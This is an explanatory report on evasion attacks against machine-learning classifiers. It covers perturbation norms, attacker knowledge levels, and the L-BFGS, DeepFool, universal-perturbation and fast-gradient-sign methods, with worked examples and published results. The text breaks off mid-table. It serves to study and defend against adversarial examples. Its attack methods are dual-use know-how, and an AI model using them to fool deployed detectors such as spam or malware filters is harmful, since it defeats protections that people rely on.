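# White-box and black-box evasion attacks on machine-learning classifiers, compared by attacker knowledge, perturbation norm and required input

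## What is an evasion attack, and how are such attacks classified?

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. For example, a spammer might pad a message with words typical of ordinary mail until the filter lets it through. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes an attack on an image classifier, in which hard-to-see changes to a set of correctly recognised photographs made the classifier label every one of them "ostrich".

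Their paper also introduced the usual term for the altered input, *adversarial example*. The *perturbation*, written δ, is the difference between the adversarial example and the original input. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify evasion as an attack on deployed models, distinct from poisoning attacks, which interfere with training, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

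Five facts are enough to compare most evasion attacks: how much access to the model the attacker needs, which norm measures the perturbation, whether the attacker wants one particular wrong label, what the attacker must have before starting (a sample of data like the training set, for example), and how much computational work the attack takes. That work is usually measured in queries, which are inputs submitted to the target model. Some white-box benchmarks use a different measure. AttackBench, which *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) uses to rank attacks, counts each forward and backward pass through the network.

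Research on evasion attacks is older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to work on spam filtering in 2004 and object to the common starting date of 2014, when the ostrich result drew wide attention. In 2004 Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, studied classifiers whose data an adversary manipulates to produce false negatives. A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the adversary knows the classifier perfectly, and gave efficient algorithms for reverse engineering a linear spam filter well enough to attack it. (NIST's history goes back to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, but that paper concerns malicious errors in training data, which is closer to poisoning.) In 2013 two groups independently introduced gradient-based attacks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against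 machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper put online in 2017, used gradient descent to get malicious PDF files past support vector machines and small neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues did something similar to deep image classifiers.

### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier takes an input x, for instance an image written out as a list of pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and assigns it to one of several classes. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a neural network does this in two stages. Its layers first compute one raw number per class. These numbers are the *logits*, Z(x). A function called softmax then turns the logits into *confidence scores*, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1:

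$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest score. Suppose there are three classes and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Softmax divides each exponential by this sum, which gives confidence scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model predicts the first class. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the predicted class is always the one with the largest logit.

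Training also needs a *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong an output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's confidence score. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.67, or about 0.41, if the first class is correct, and about 2.41 if the third class is correct.

During training, the computer works out the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters θ (its weights and biases) and adjusts the parameters to bring the loss down. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead:

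$$\nabla_x\, \mathrm{loss}(F(x), y)$$

Here y is the correct class. This gradient has one entry per input value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Chen and Liu (2022) point out in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* that the automatic differentiation in ordinary deep-learning packages can compute it by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses. A small step along the gradient raises the loss and so lowers the confidence score of the correct class.

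A gradient only describes the model's behaviour very close to x, and sometimes it helps the attacker little. When Biggio and colleagues ran plain gradient descent against their PDF detectors, the neural networks seemed much more robust than the support vector machines. This was because the networks' output was almost flat far from the decision boundary (the surface where the predicted label changes), so the descent stalled after a few steps for most malicious files. They then added a term to the objective that pulled each malicious file towards known legitimate ones, and the descent crossed the boundary far more often. Researchers now use the term *gradient masking* for cases like this, where the gradients are useless to the attacker although adversarial examples exist nearby.

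### Measuring the perturbation

Four measures of the size of δ are in common use. Three of them are members or limits of one family, the Lp norms, defined for p ≥ 1 by

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting p to 1 and 2 gives L1 and L2, and L∞ is the limit as p approaches infinity. L0 is not strictly a norm, but researchers usually treat it as one. For a four-pixel image and the perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.1, 0), the four have the following values.

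| Norm | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed values | two non-zero entries | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.1 | 0.4 |
| L2 | Euclidean length of the change | √(0.09 + 0.01) | 0.316 |
| L∞ | largest single change | max(0.3, 0.1) | 0.3 |

The last three values are close together on four pixels but not on real images. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set, have 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels. Switching one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1 in all four norms. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in L∞, 2.8 in L2, 78.4 in L1 and 784 in L0. The second change is ten times smaller than the first in L∞ but larger in the other three norms, so calling a perturbation "small" is meaningless unless the norm is known.

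The measured size of a perturbation also depends on the scale of the inputs. Carlini and Wagner report all distances with pixel values from 0 to 1, whereas image files usually store them from 0 to 255. In their MNIST demonstration, Biggio and colleagues allowed a total grey-level change of 5,000, which is an L1 distance of 19.6 on the 0-to-1 scale.

The L0 norm suits an attacker who can change only a few pixels, while the L∞ norm suits one who can change every pixel but must keep each change too faint to notice. In the PDF experiments, the inputs were counts of keywords in the file, so the L1 distance was the number of keywords the attacker had inserted. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms perfectly measures what a person would notice.

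### Two forms of the attack problem

With a norm chosen, the attacker can pose the problem in two ways. In a *minimum-norm* attack, the attacker looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)\neq y,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

In a *fixed-budget* attack, the attacker sets a limit ε on the size of the perturbation and looks for any misclassification within it:

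$$\min_{\delta}\ g(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

The function g is the attacker's loss, which is low when the model is wrong. The simplest choice is the negative of the training loss. The constraint that x + δ lie in [0,1]^d, where d is the number of input values, keeps the result a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

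The two 2013 papers already differed on this. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the closest misclassified image, so they posed the minimum-norm problem. Biggio and colleagues fixed a budget instead. They argued that a defender can catch an example that only just crosses the decision boundary by shifting the decision threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker would use the whole budget to get the file misclassified with high confidence.

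Chen and Liu list a third formulation, in which the attacker minimises the sum ‖δ‖ₚ + λ·g with no hard constraint on either part. In practice this is mostly a way of solving the minimum-norm problem. The requirement that the label change is hard to optimise directly because labels jump between values and provide no useful gradient. A weighted penalty is smooth, and the attacker can search over λ until the attack just succeeds.

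A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each input, while a fixed-budget attack returns only whether it succeeded. Experimenters average those outcomes into a success rate, the share of inputs that the model gets wrong within ε. The share it still gets right is its *robust accuracy* at ε. Distances carry more information because they yield a success rate for every ε. Suppose a model classifies five test inputs correctly, and the smallest perturbations found for them are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. At ε = 0.3 the success rate is 60% and the robust accuracy is 40%. At ε = 0.5 they are 80% and 20%. Cinà and colleagues warn against relying on a single ε because an attack can do well at one value and poorly at another.

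Whichever form the attacker picks, a perturbation that works proves that the smallest successful one is no larger, but a failed attack proves very little, since a better attack might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured with a weak attack is therefore too high, sometimes by a great deal.

Both forms above are *untargeted*, meaning any wrong class will do. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker picks a class t in advance and requires C(x + δ) = t, and g becomes the loss measured against t. Targeted attacks are at least as hard as untargeted ones, because the nearest wrong class is at least as close as any particular one. An attacker could in principle run an untargeted attack by targeting every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result, which is how Carlini and Wagner think of it. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Examples* that the distinction disappears with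 two classes, because there is only one wrong class.

In this report, a "targeted" attack always means one that aims at a chosen wrong class. The older security literature uses the word differently. Biggio and Roli call an attack "targeted" if it is aimed at particular samples, such as a given user's mail, and "error-specific" if it aims at a chosen wrong class.

### A linear example

A classifier with two features and a straight decision boundary is simple enough to solve by hand, and it shows what the choice of norm does to an attack. Let the score be

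$$s(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + b$$

and let the label change when the score falls below 0. (For a two-class network, one can think of s as the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other.) The input to attack has score 1. To reach the boundary, the attacker needs a perturbation with 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ = −1, and a hair more to cross it. Infinitely many perturbations satisfy that equation, so the norm decides which of them is smallest.

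In L2, the shortest route to a line is the perpendicular, which runs along the weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the formula:

$$\delta = -\frac{s(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w = -\frac{1}{25}(3, 4) = (-0.12,\ -0.16)$$

Its length is 0.2. Both features move, the second one more, in proportion to their weights.

The L∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest change to any single feature, so once the attacker has moved one feature by some amount, moving the other by the same amount doesn't increase the norm. The smallest successful perturbation therefore moves both features equally, each in the direction that lowers the score. A move of size m lowers the score by 3m + 4m = 7m. The score has to fall by 1, so m = 1/7 and δ = (−1/7, −1/7). The direction of δ depends only on the signs of the weights.

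The L1 norm measures the total change across all features. Changing the second feature by one unit lowers the score by 4, compared with 3 for the first, so the attacker should change only the second: δ = (0, −0.25), which has an L1 norm of 0.25. The L0 norm counts how many features change. Changing either feature alone is enough, provided that its allowed range is large enough.

Here are the three perturbations measured in each other's norms.

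| Smallest in | δ | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, −0.25) | **0.25** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| L2 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.28 | **0.2** | 0.16 |
| L∞ | (−1/7, −1/7) | 0.286 | 0.202 | **0.143** |

Each is the best in its own column and beaten in the others. The margins are thin because there are only two features. The general rule comes from Hölder's inequality, which bounds the change in score by the size of the perturbation times the size of the weights in a paired norm:

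$$|w\cdot\delta| \le \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

The smallest perturbation in Lp therefore has size |s(x)| / ‖w‖_q. For L2, q is also 2, so the size is 1/5. For L∞, q is 1 and the size is 1/(3 + 4) = 1/7. For L1, q is ∞ and the size is 1/4.

The direction of a perturbation matters at least as much as its size. The perturbation (0.16, −0.12) also has an L2 length of 0.2, but it runs parallel to the boundary and changes the score by 3 × 0.16 − 4 × 0.12 = 0. A larger perturbation in the same direction wouldn't change the predicted class either. An evasion attack differs from random noise of the same size because the attacker chooses a direction that changes the score.

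Biggio and colleagues observed the L1 solution, which puts the whole change into one feature, when they attacked a linear support vector machine with an L1 limit. The algorithm kept inserting the most heavily weighted keyword and would move on to the next only when the first reached its permitted maximum. The keyword was usually `/Linearized`, and 5 to 10 insertions were almost always enough to evade the classifier. The attacker could only add keywords, because deleting an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but this restriction gave little protection.

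### What the attacker knows

Every answer in the linear example used the weights 3 and 4. The most common way to classify attacks is by whether the attacker has such weights, and Vassilev and colleagues define three levels of attacker knowledge.

A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of layers) and the hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). This strong assumption is used to test a system against the worst case, and the definition also includes attackers who know which defences are in place and adapt to them. A *black-box* attacker has minimal knowledge or none. They may be able to submit queries and read the predictions, as any customer of a cloud service can, but they know nothing else about how the model was built. A *gray-box* attacker falls in between. For instance, they may know the architecture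 but not the parameters, or they may know how the system turns raw files into features and have data resembling the training set.

One of NIST's examples of a gray-box attacker is someone who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. For evasion, not knowing the training data makes no important difference, because the gradient with respect to the input depends only on the architecture and the parameters (and, for the loss, on the label). In their chapter on evasion, Vassilev and colleagues describe the white-box attacker as one who knows just the architecture and the parameters, and that narrower definition is more useful here.

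Black-box attacks divide further by what a query returns. The attacker sees the confidence scores in a *score-based* attack, but only the predicted label in a *decision-based* (or hard-label) attack. An attacker who cannot query the target can still mount a *transfer attack* by computing an adversarial example on their own *substitute model* and then using it against the target.

| What the attacker has | Category | What it makes possible |
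|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameters | White-box | Exact gradients |
| Some of the internals, such as the architecture or the features | Gray-box | A substitute model of the same kind as the target |
| Queries that return confidence scores | Black-box, score-based | Estimates of the gradient from changes in the scores |
| Queries that return only a label | Black-box, decision-based | A search for the decision boundary by trial and error |
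| No queries | Black-box, transfer | An attack on a substitute model, in the hope that it carries over |

The rows can overlap, so they are not strictly ordered. A gray-box attacker may also have queries, and a transfer attacker who has some can use them to label data for the substitute model.

An attacker without the model's parameters can do almost as well as one who has them. Biggio and colleagues repeated their PDF attack with an attacker who knew the features and the type of classifier but had neither the weights nor the training data. This attacker collected 100 files, a fifth as many as the target had trained on, labeled them by querying the target, and trained a substitute on the result. Attacks computed on the substitute evaded the target only slightly less often than attacks with perfect knowledge. The problem was small, with around 100 keyword features, and the attacker knew exactly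 what those features were, so the result is weaker evidence about a large image classifier behind a paid interface.

The "no knowledge" label at the bottom of the table is an exaggeration. Biggio and Roli observe that an attacker always knows what task the classifier performs, and must have some idea of which changes to the input could affect it. Their example is a malware detector that watches what a program does when it runs. An attacker who hides extra code that never executes will not alter the detector's output, however many queries they send. With images the attacker knows much more, since the features are the pixels, and anyone told that a network sorts animals can guess that it was trained on pictures of animals. Biggio and Roli therefore describe the "zero-knowledge" attacker as someone with rough estimates of the data, the features, the algorithm and the parameters.

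## How do L-BFGS and DeepFool find a small Euclidean change?

L-BFGS and DeepFool are white-box attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, in L2, that changes a network's label. The L-BFGS attack, which produced the ostrich images of 2013, runs a general-purpose optimiser on the whole problem, which is slow. DeepFool, from 2015, treats the network as linear, steps to where the decision boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes. It usually needs only a few steps, which made it fast enough for its developers to use as a component of a larger attack.

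### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues start with an image x and a target class t, and pose the minimum-norm problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad C(x+\delta)=t,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

They solve it in the weighted form that the previous section introduced, with the constant on the distance:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\|\delta\|_2 + \mathrm{loss}(F(x+\delta),\,t) \quad \text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

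The loss is measured against the target class t, so it falls as the network assigns t a higher probability. The constant c sets the weight of distance relative to loss. No single value of c suits every image, so the attacker has to search for a suitable value for each one.

The linear classifier of the previous section, whose boundary lies 0.2 from the input, shows what c does. Take cross-entropy as the loss and ignore the limits on pixel values. With c = 1, the weighted sum is smallest at a distance of 0.48, so the attack succeeds with a perturbation more than twice as long as necessary. With c = 2.5, the minimum lies exactly on the boundary. With c = 3 it lies at 0.12, short of the boundary, and from about c = 3.7 upwards the best perturbation is no perturbation at all. The attacker therefore wants the largest c that still works. (Szegedy and colleagues write of finding the *minimum* c,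 which would be right if c multiplied the loss. Carlini and Wagner restate the search as one for the c that gives the smallest distance.)

Tabacof and Valle (2015) describe one way to do this search in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*. They put their constant on the loss, so they look for the smallest value that works. They start near zero and double the constant until the optimiser returns an image with the target label, then bisect between a value that fails and one that succeeds. To save time, they start each run from the perturbation that an earlier run found.

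The optimiser is L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), which estimates a function's curvature from its last few gradients and so chooses better steps than plain gradient descent. Tabacof and Valle point out that L-BFGS is practical here because the attacker optimises only the input values. An MNIST image has 784 of these, and an input to the network they attacked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 146,523. Training, by comparison, can involve hundreds of millions of weights. The box-constrained version, L-BFGS-B, also accepts a lower and an upper limit on every variable, so every candidate is a valid image without trimming.

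Szegedy and colleagues note that this method would find the smallest perturbation if the loss were convex. A neural network's loss generally has many local minima, and L-BFGS descends to one that depends on where it starts. The attack returns a perturbation that works, but a smaller one may exist.

Tabacof and Valle show that the untargeted problem, where any wrong label will do, is non-convex even for a linear model, because the images with a wrong label surround the region with the right one. They judged that targeting every wrong class in turn would take too much computation on ImageNet, so they drew the target labels at random.

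### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example with a hard-to-see change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They reported distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, multiplying this by √784 = 28 gives the L2 length of the change.

| MNIST model | Test error | Change per pixel | L2 length |
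|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear, heavy weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Classifier on an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

These are the average distortions that reduced training-set accuracy to 0%. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, more than doubled the distortion needed to attack the linear model but nearly tripled the test error.

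On AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, about a tenth of the MNIST figures and less than two levels per pixel on a 0-to-255 scale. Some of the difference comes from the measure, which averages over input values. AlexNet takes in about 150,000 values, nearly 200 times as many as an MNIST classifier, so a change of 0.0065 in each adds up to an L2 length of roughly 2.5, which is no shorter than a typical MNIST perturbation.

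Random noise does far less damage. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, the digits became hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. With noise of 0.3, the two networks with hidden layers made errors on only 5% and 4.3% of images. The adversarial perturbations that took both to 100% error were about a fifth of that size. (Many of them also fooled networks other than the one they were computed for, which matters for attacks on a substitute model.)

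Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. Tabacof and Valle tested how small these pockets are by adding noise to 125 adversarial examples for each of three classifiers. Moving the examples completely out of the wrong class took noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial perturbation, especially on ImageNet, so the pockets aren't tiny. The direction of random noise better explains its weakness. In d dimensions, a random vector has only about 1/√d of its length along any chosen direction, or 1/28 for MNIST.

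| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | White-box | L2 | Targeted | One image and a target class | A full optimisation for every value of c; seconds to about a minute per image on a 2015 laptop |

### DeepFool

For a linear classifier no search is necessary, since the shortest way to the boundary is the perpendicular. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues apply that formula to a network by replacing the network, at each step, with its linear approximation at the current point. With two classes and a score s that changes sign at the boundary, the step is

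$$\delta_i = -\frac{s(x_i)}{\|\nabla s(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\nabla s(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i+\delta_i$$

This is the linear solution with the gradient in place of the weights. It is also a form of Newton's method for finding a zero of a function.

With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary, and the attack has to choose between them. DeepFool works as follows, where f_k is the network's output for class k and y is the label the network gave the original image.

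1. For every other class k, compute the gap in output, f′_k = f_k(x_i) − f_y(x_i), and the difference in gradients, w′_k = ∇f_k(x_i) − ∇f_y(x_i).
2. Estimate the distance to each boundary as |f′_k| / ‖w′_k‖₂, and let l be the class with the smallest.
3. Step to that boundary:

$$\delta_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_2^2}\,w'_l, \qquad x_{i+1}=x_i+\delta_i$$

4. If the label is still y, go back to step 1. Otherwise stop, and add up all the steps.

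The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose class A scores 1 below the original label and class B scores 3 below it, and the gradient differences have lengths 2 and 10. Dividing each score gap by the corresponding length gives a distance of 0.5 to the boundary with A and 0.3 to the boundary with B, so DeepFool moves the input toward the boundary with B.

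DeepFool's steps often converge to a point on the decision boundary, where two classes tie. The algorithm therefore multiplies the total perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02, to push the image just across. Unlike the L-BFGS attack, DeepFool as published has no box constraint, so pixel values can leave the valid range unless the attacker clips them.

DeepFool is untargeted because of steps 2 and 4. It moves toward whichever boundary appears closest, which may change from one iteration to the next, and stops at any wrong label. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, state that it cannot be used for targeted attacks. This is true of the algorithm as published, but an attacker could in principle fix l in advance and continue until the network predicts it. Their library also lets the user limit the number of classes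 that DeepFool considers, which matters on ImageNet because step 1 otherwise requires gradients for 1,000 classes.

The same procedure works for other norms. For Lp, with q = p/(p − 1), DeepFool divides by ‖w′_k‖_q when it estimates the distances, and the step becomes

$$\delta_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_q^q}\,|w'_l|^{q-1}\odot \mathrm{sign}(w'_l)$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For L∞, q is 1 and the step simplifies to (|f′_l| / ‖w′_l‖₁) · sign(w′_l), which moves every pixel by the same amount, as in the linear example.

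### The authors' comparison

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. They divided the L2 length of each perturbation by that of the image and averaged the ratios. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour pictures in ten classes.

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
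|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20%, 0.11 s | 25%, over 4 s | 100%, 0.02 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11%, 0.05 s | 12%, over 2 s | 39%, 0.01 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3%, 1.1 s | 2.4%, over 50 s | 12%, 0.18 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0%, 0.22 s | 3.9%, over 7 s | 13%, 0.05 s |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27%, 0.51 s | not given | 3.5%, 0.05 s |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19%, 0.80 s | not given | 4.7%, 0.08 s |

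DeepFool's perturbations were 4% to 23% shorter than those of L-BFGS, and it was more than 30 times as fast on all four networks. The ImageNet times come from a graphics card and the others from a laptop. DeepFool typically needed fewer than three iterations. On GoogLeNet, a perturbation about 1/500 the length of the image was enough to change the classification.

DeepFool's large margin over the fast gradient sign method partly reflects how the two were compared. The table measures L2, but the fast gradient sign method is designed for L∞. The experiment also used one step size for a whole dataset, the smallest that fooled 90% of the images, so easy images were changed much more than necessary. When DeepFool was run in its L∞ form and both attacks were measured in L∞, DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller, but the margin fell to a factor of 2 to 3. Such tables generally call for a little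 caution. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observe in *AttackBench* that each new attack is reported to outperform its predecessors, but in experiments with different models, settings and computing budgets.

An attack that overshoots can also give misleading results when used to test a defence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the Network in Network model further on fast-gradient-sign examples, then measured its robustness with both DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method. The fast gradient sign method exaggerated the effect of the training and missed a loss of robustness that DeepFool detected after the first pass through the data.

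### How close DeepFool gets to the minimum

"DeepFool: A Simple and Accurate Method to Fool Deep Neural Networks" does not claim that its greedy method finds the shortest perturbation. A small example shows how the method can go wrong. Suppose the score is s(x) = 1 − x₁ − 2x₂², which has a curved boundary, and the attack starts at (0, 0.25). The score there is 0.875 and the gradient is (−1, −1), so DeepFool steps by (0.4375, 0.4375), a distance of 0.62. The score at the new point is −0.38, so the step has overshot the boundary, where the score is 0. The attack stops there because the label has changed.

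The nearest boundary point is only 0.43 away. DeepFool's perturbation is longer than this mostly because it goes well past the boundary. If the attacker shortened it until it only just worked, its length would be 0.47. The rest of the excess arises because the perturbation points at 45 degrees instead of 69, the direction of the shortest route.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, found both errors in real networks. On a CIFAR-10 network, many of DeepFool's perturbations still worked when scaled down to about 90% of their length. They also measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary, which should be 1 for the shortest perturbation. It was 0.89 on the small LeNet but 0.14 on the deeper ResNet-18, so DeepFool's direction on ResNet-18 was far from the best one.

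SuperDeepFool addresses this by adding a projection. Once DeepFool has crossed the boundary, SuperDeepFool takes the gradient at that point and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along it. In the example above, this turns the direction from 45 degrees to 70. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the median L2 length fell from 0.26 to 0.09, while the number of gradient computations rose from 14 to 25. On ImageNet, the length fell from 0.31 to 0.09 and the gradient computations rose from 23 to 37. Other attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's from 2016, also beat DeepFool in these tests but needed far more computation. DeepFool remains a quick way to get an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, but on modern networks that bound can be about three times too high.

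| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | White-box | L2, with versions for L∞ and other norms | Untargeted | One image | A few iterations; 14 to 23 gradient computations on ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in the 2023 tests |

### One perturbation for many images

L-BFGS and DeepFool both start afresh with every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one fixed perturbation v could change the label of most images. They set a limit ξ on its size and a target for the *fooling rate*, the share of images whose label changes:

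$$\|v\|_p\le\xi, \qquad \Pr\big(C(x+v)\neq C(x)\big)\ge 1-\tau$$

Here τ is the share of images that v may fail on. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of sample images. If v already changes an image's label, the algorithm skips that image. If not, it runs DeepFool from x + v to find the smallest extra change that would change the label, and adds this to v. It then projects v back within the limit, which for L∞ means clipping each entry to between −ξ and ξ. This projection can undo some earlier successes, so the algorithm makes several passes and stops once the fooling rate on the sample reaches 1 − τ.

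The universal perturbation attack uses DeepFool to solve a minimum-norm problem at each step, but the attack as a whole has a fixed limit on the perturbation's norm. It doesn't look for the smallest universal perturbation, and many perturbations satisfy the limit. Shuffling the sample images produces a different one each time.

The researchers used 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested the result on 50,000 others. With an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, a single perturbation changed the label of 93.7% of the test images on VGG-F, the most vulnerable of six networks, and 77.8% on VGG-19, the least vulnerable. This fooling rate counts any change of label, including on images the network had already misclassified, so it differs slightly from the success rate defined earlier. Using only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still gave a fooling rate above 30%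 on GoogLeNet.

A universal perturbation has to be much larger than one made for a single image. The L2 version limited the perturbation's length to 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. This is around 15 times the length DeepFool needed on CaffeNet, but people still hardly notice the change. The universal perturbation fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images, while random vectors of the same length fooled it on 10%.

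Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain the gap by the shape of the decision boundaries. They computed the smallest perturbation for each of many images, which gives the direction perpendicular to the boundary near that image. Most of these directions lay close to a subspace with few dimensions, which would explain how a single perturbation can do much better than noise. A random vector of length 2,000 from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind fooled 38% of new images, nearly four times the rate for ordinary random vectors. Further training on universally perturbed images helped a little, lowering the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation on VGG-F from 93.7% to 76.2%, but repeating the training brought no further improvement.

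A universal perturbation is practical because the attacker computes it in advance and then only has to add it to each new image, with no gradient or query. It may also work on a network that the attacker has never seen. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the five other networks. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to intrusion detection, and *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) searches for the perturbation with an evolutionary algorithm. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers an attacker who places a patch by the roadside without knowing which model a passing car uses.

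| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | White-box to compute, none to apply | L2 or L∞, within a fixed budget | Untargeted | A set of images like those the target will see; 10,000 in the main experiments | Several passes, each with up to one DeepFool run per image; afterwards one addition per image |

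## How do gradient-sign attacks use a fixed limit on every pixel?

Gradient-sign attacks try to raise the classifier's loss as far as possible while changing each pixel by at most a fixed limit, ε, whereas L-BFGS and DeepFool look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Its successors take many smaller steps, which requires more computation but is much more effective.

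### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by replacing the loss with its linear approximation around the input. If h is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then

$$\mathrm{loss}(F(x+\delta),y)\approx \mathrm{loss}(F(x),y)+\sum_i h_i\,\delta_i$$

Only the sum depends on δ, so this is the linear problem of the first section with h in place of the weights. Under an L∞ limit the best perturbation again moves every pixel by the full amount, here in the direction that raises the loss:

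$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(h)$$

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the |hᵢ|, or ε‖h‖₁. The method is exact for logistic regression, a linear two-class classifier, meaning that no other perturbation within the limit raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on unmodified digits and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

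For a targeted attack the sign flips, because the attacker now wants to lower the loss measured against the target class t:

$$\text{untargeted: } x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}(F(x),y)\big)\qquad \text{targeted: } x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}(F(x),t)\big)$$

The untargeted formula needs a label y. When testing a defence, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, recommend using the label that the network itself predicts instead of the true label. They had trained a network on FGSM examples and found that it classified new FGSM examples more accurately than clean images. Their explanation is that one step computed from the true label alters the image in a simple, predictable way, and the network had learned to infer the label from the alteration.

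### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues offered FGSM as evidence for a theory of why adversarial examples exist. If a linear score has n inputs whose weights have an average magnitude of m, a gradient-sign perturbation of ε per input changes the score by εmn. This change grows with the number of inputs, while the L∞ norm stays at ε. With m = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit change the score by 7.84. If the signs were random, most of the changes would cancel and the total would typically be about 0.28. For an ImageNet classifier with 150,000 inputs and the same average weight, changing each input by 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store, would move the score by about 59.

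Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make neural networks nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. If so, a perturbation computed for a linear model should also cause errors in a neural network. They tested this on three models.

| Model | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear), MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
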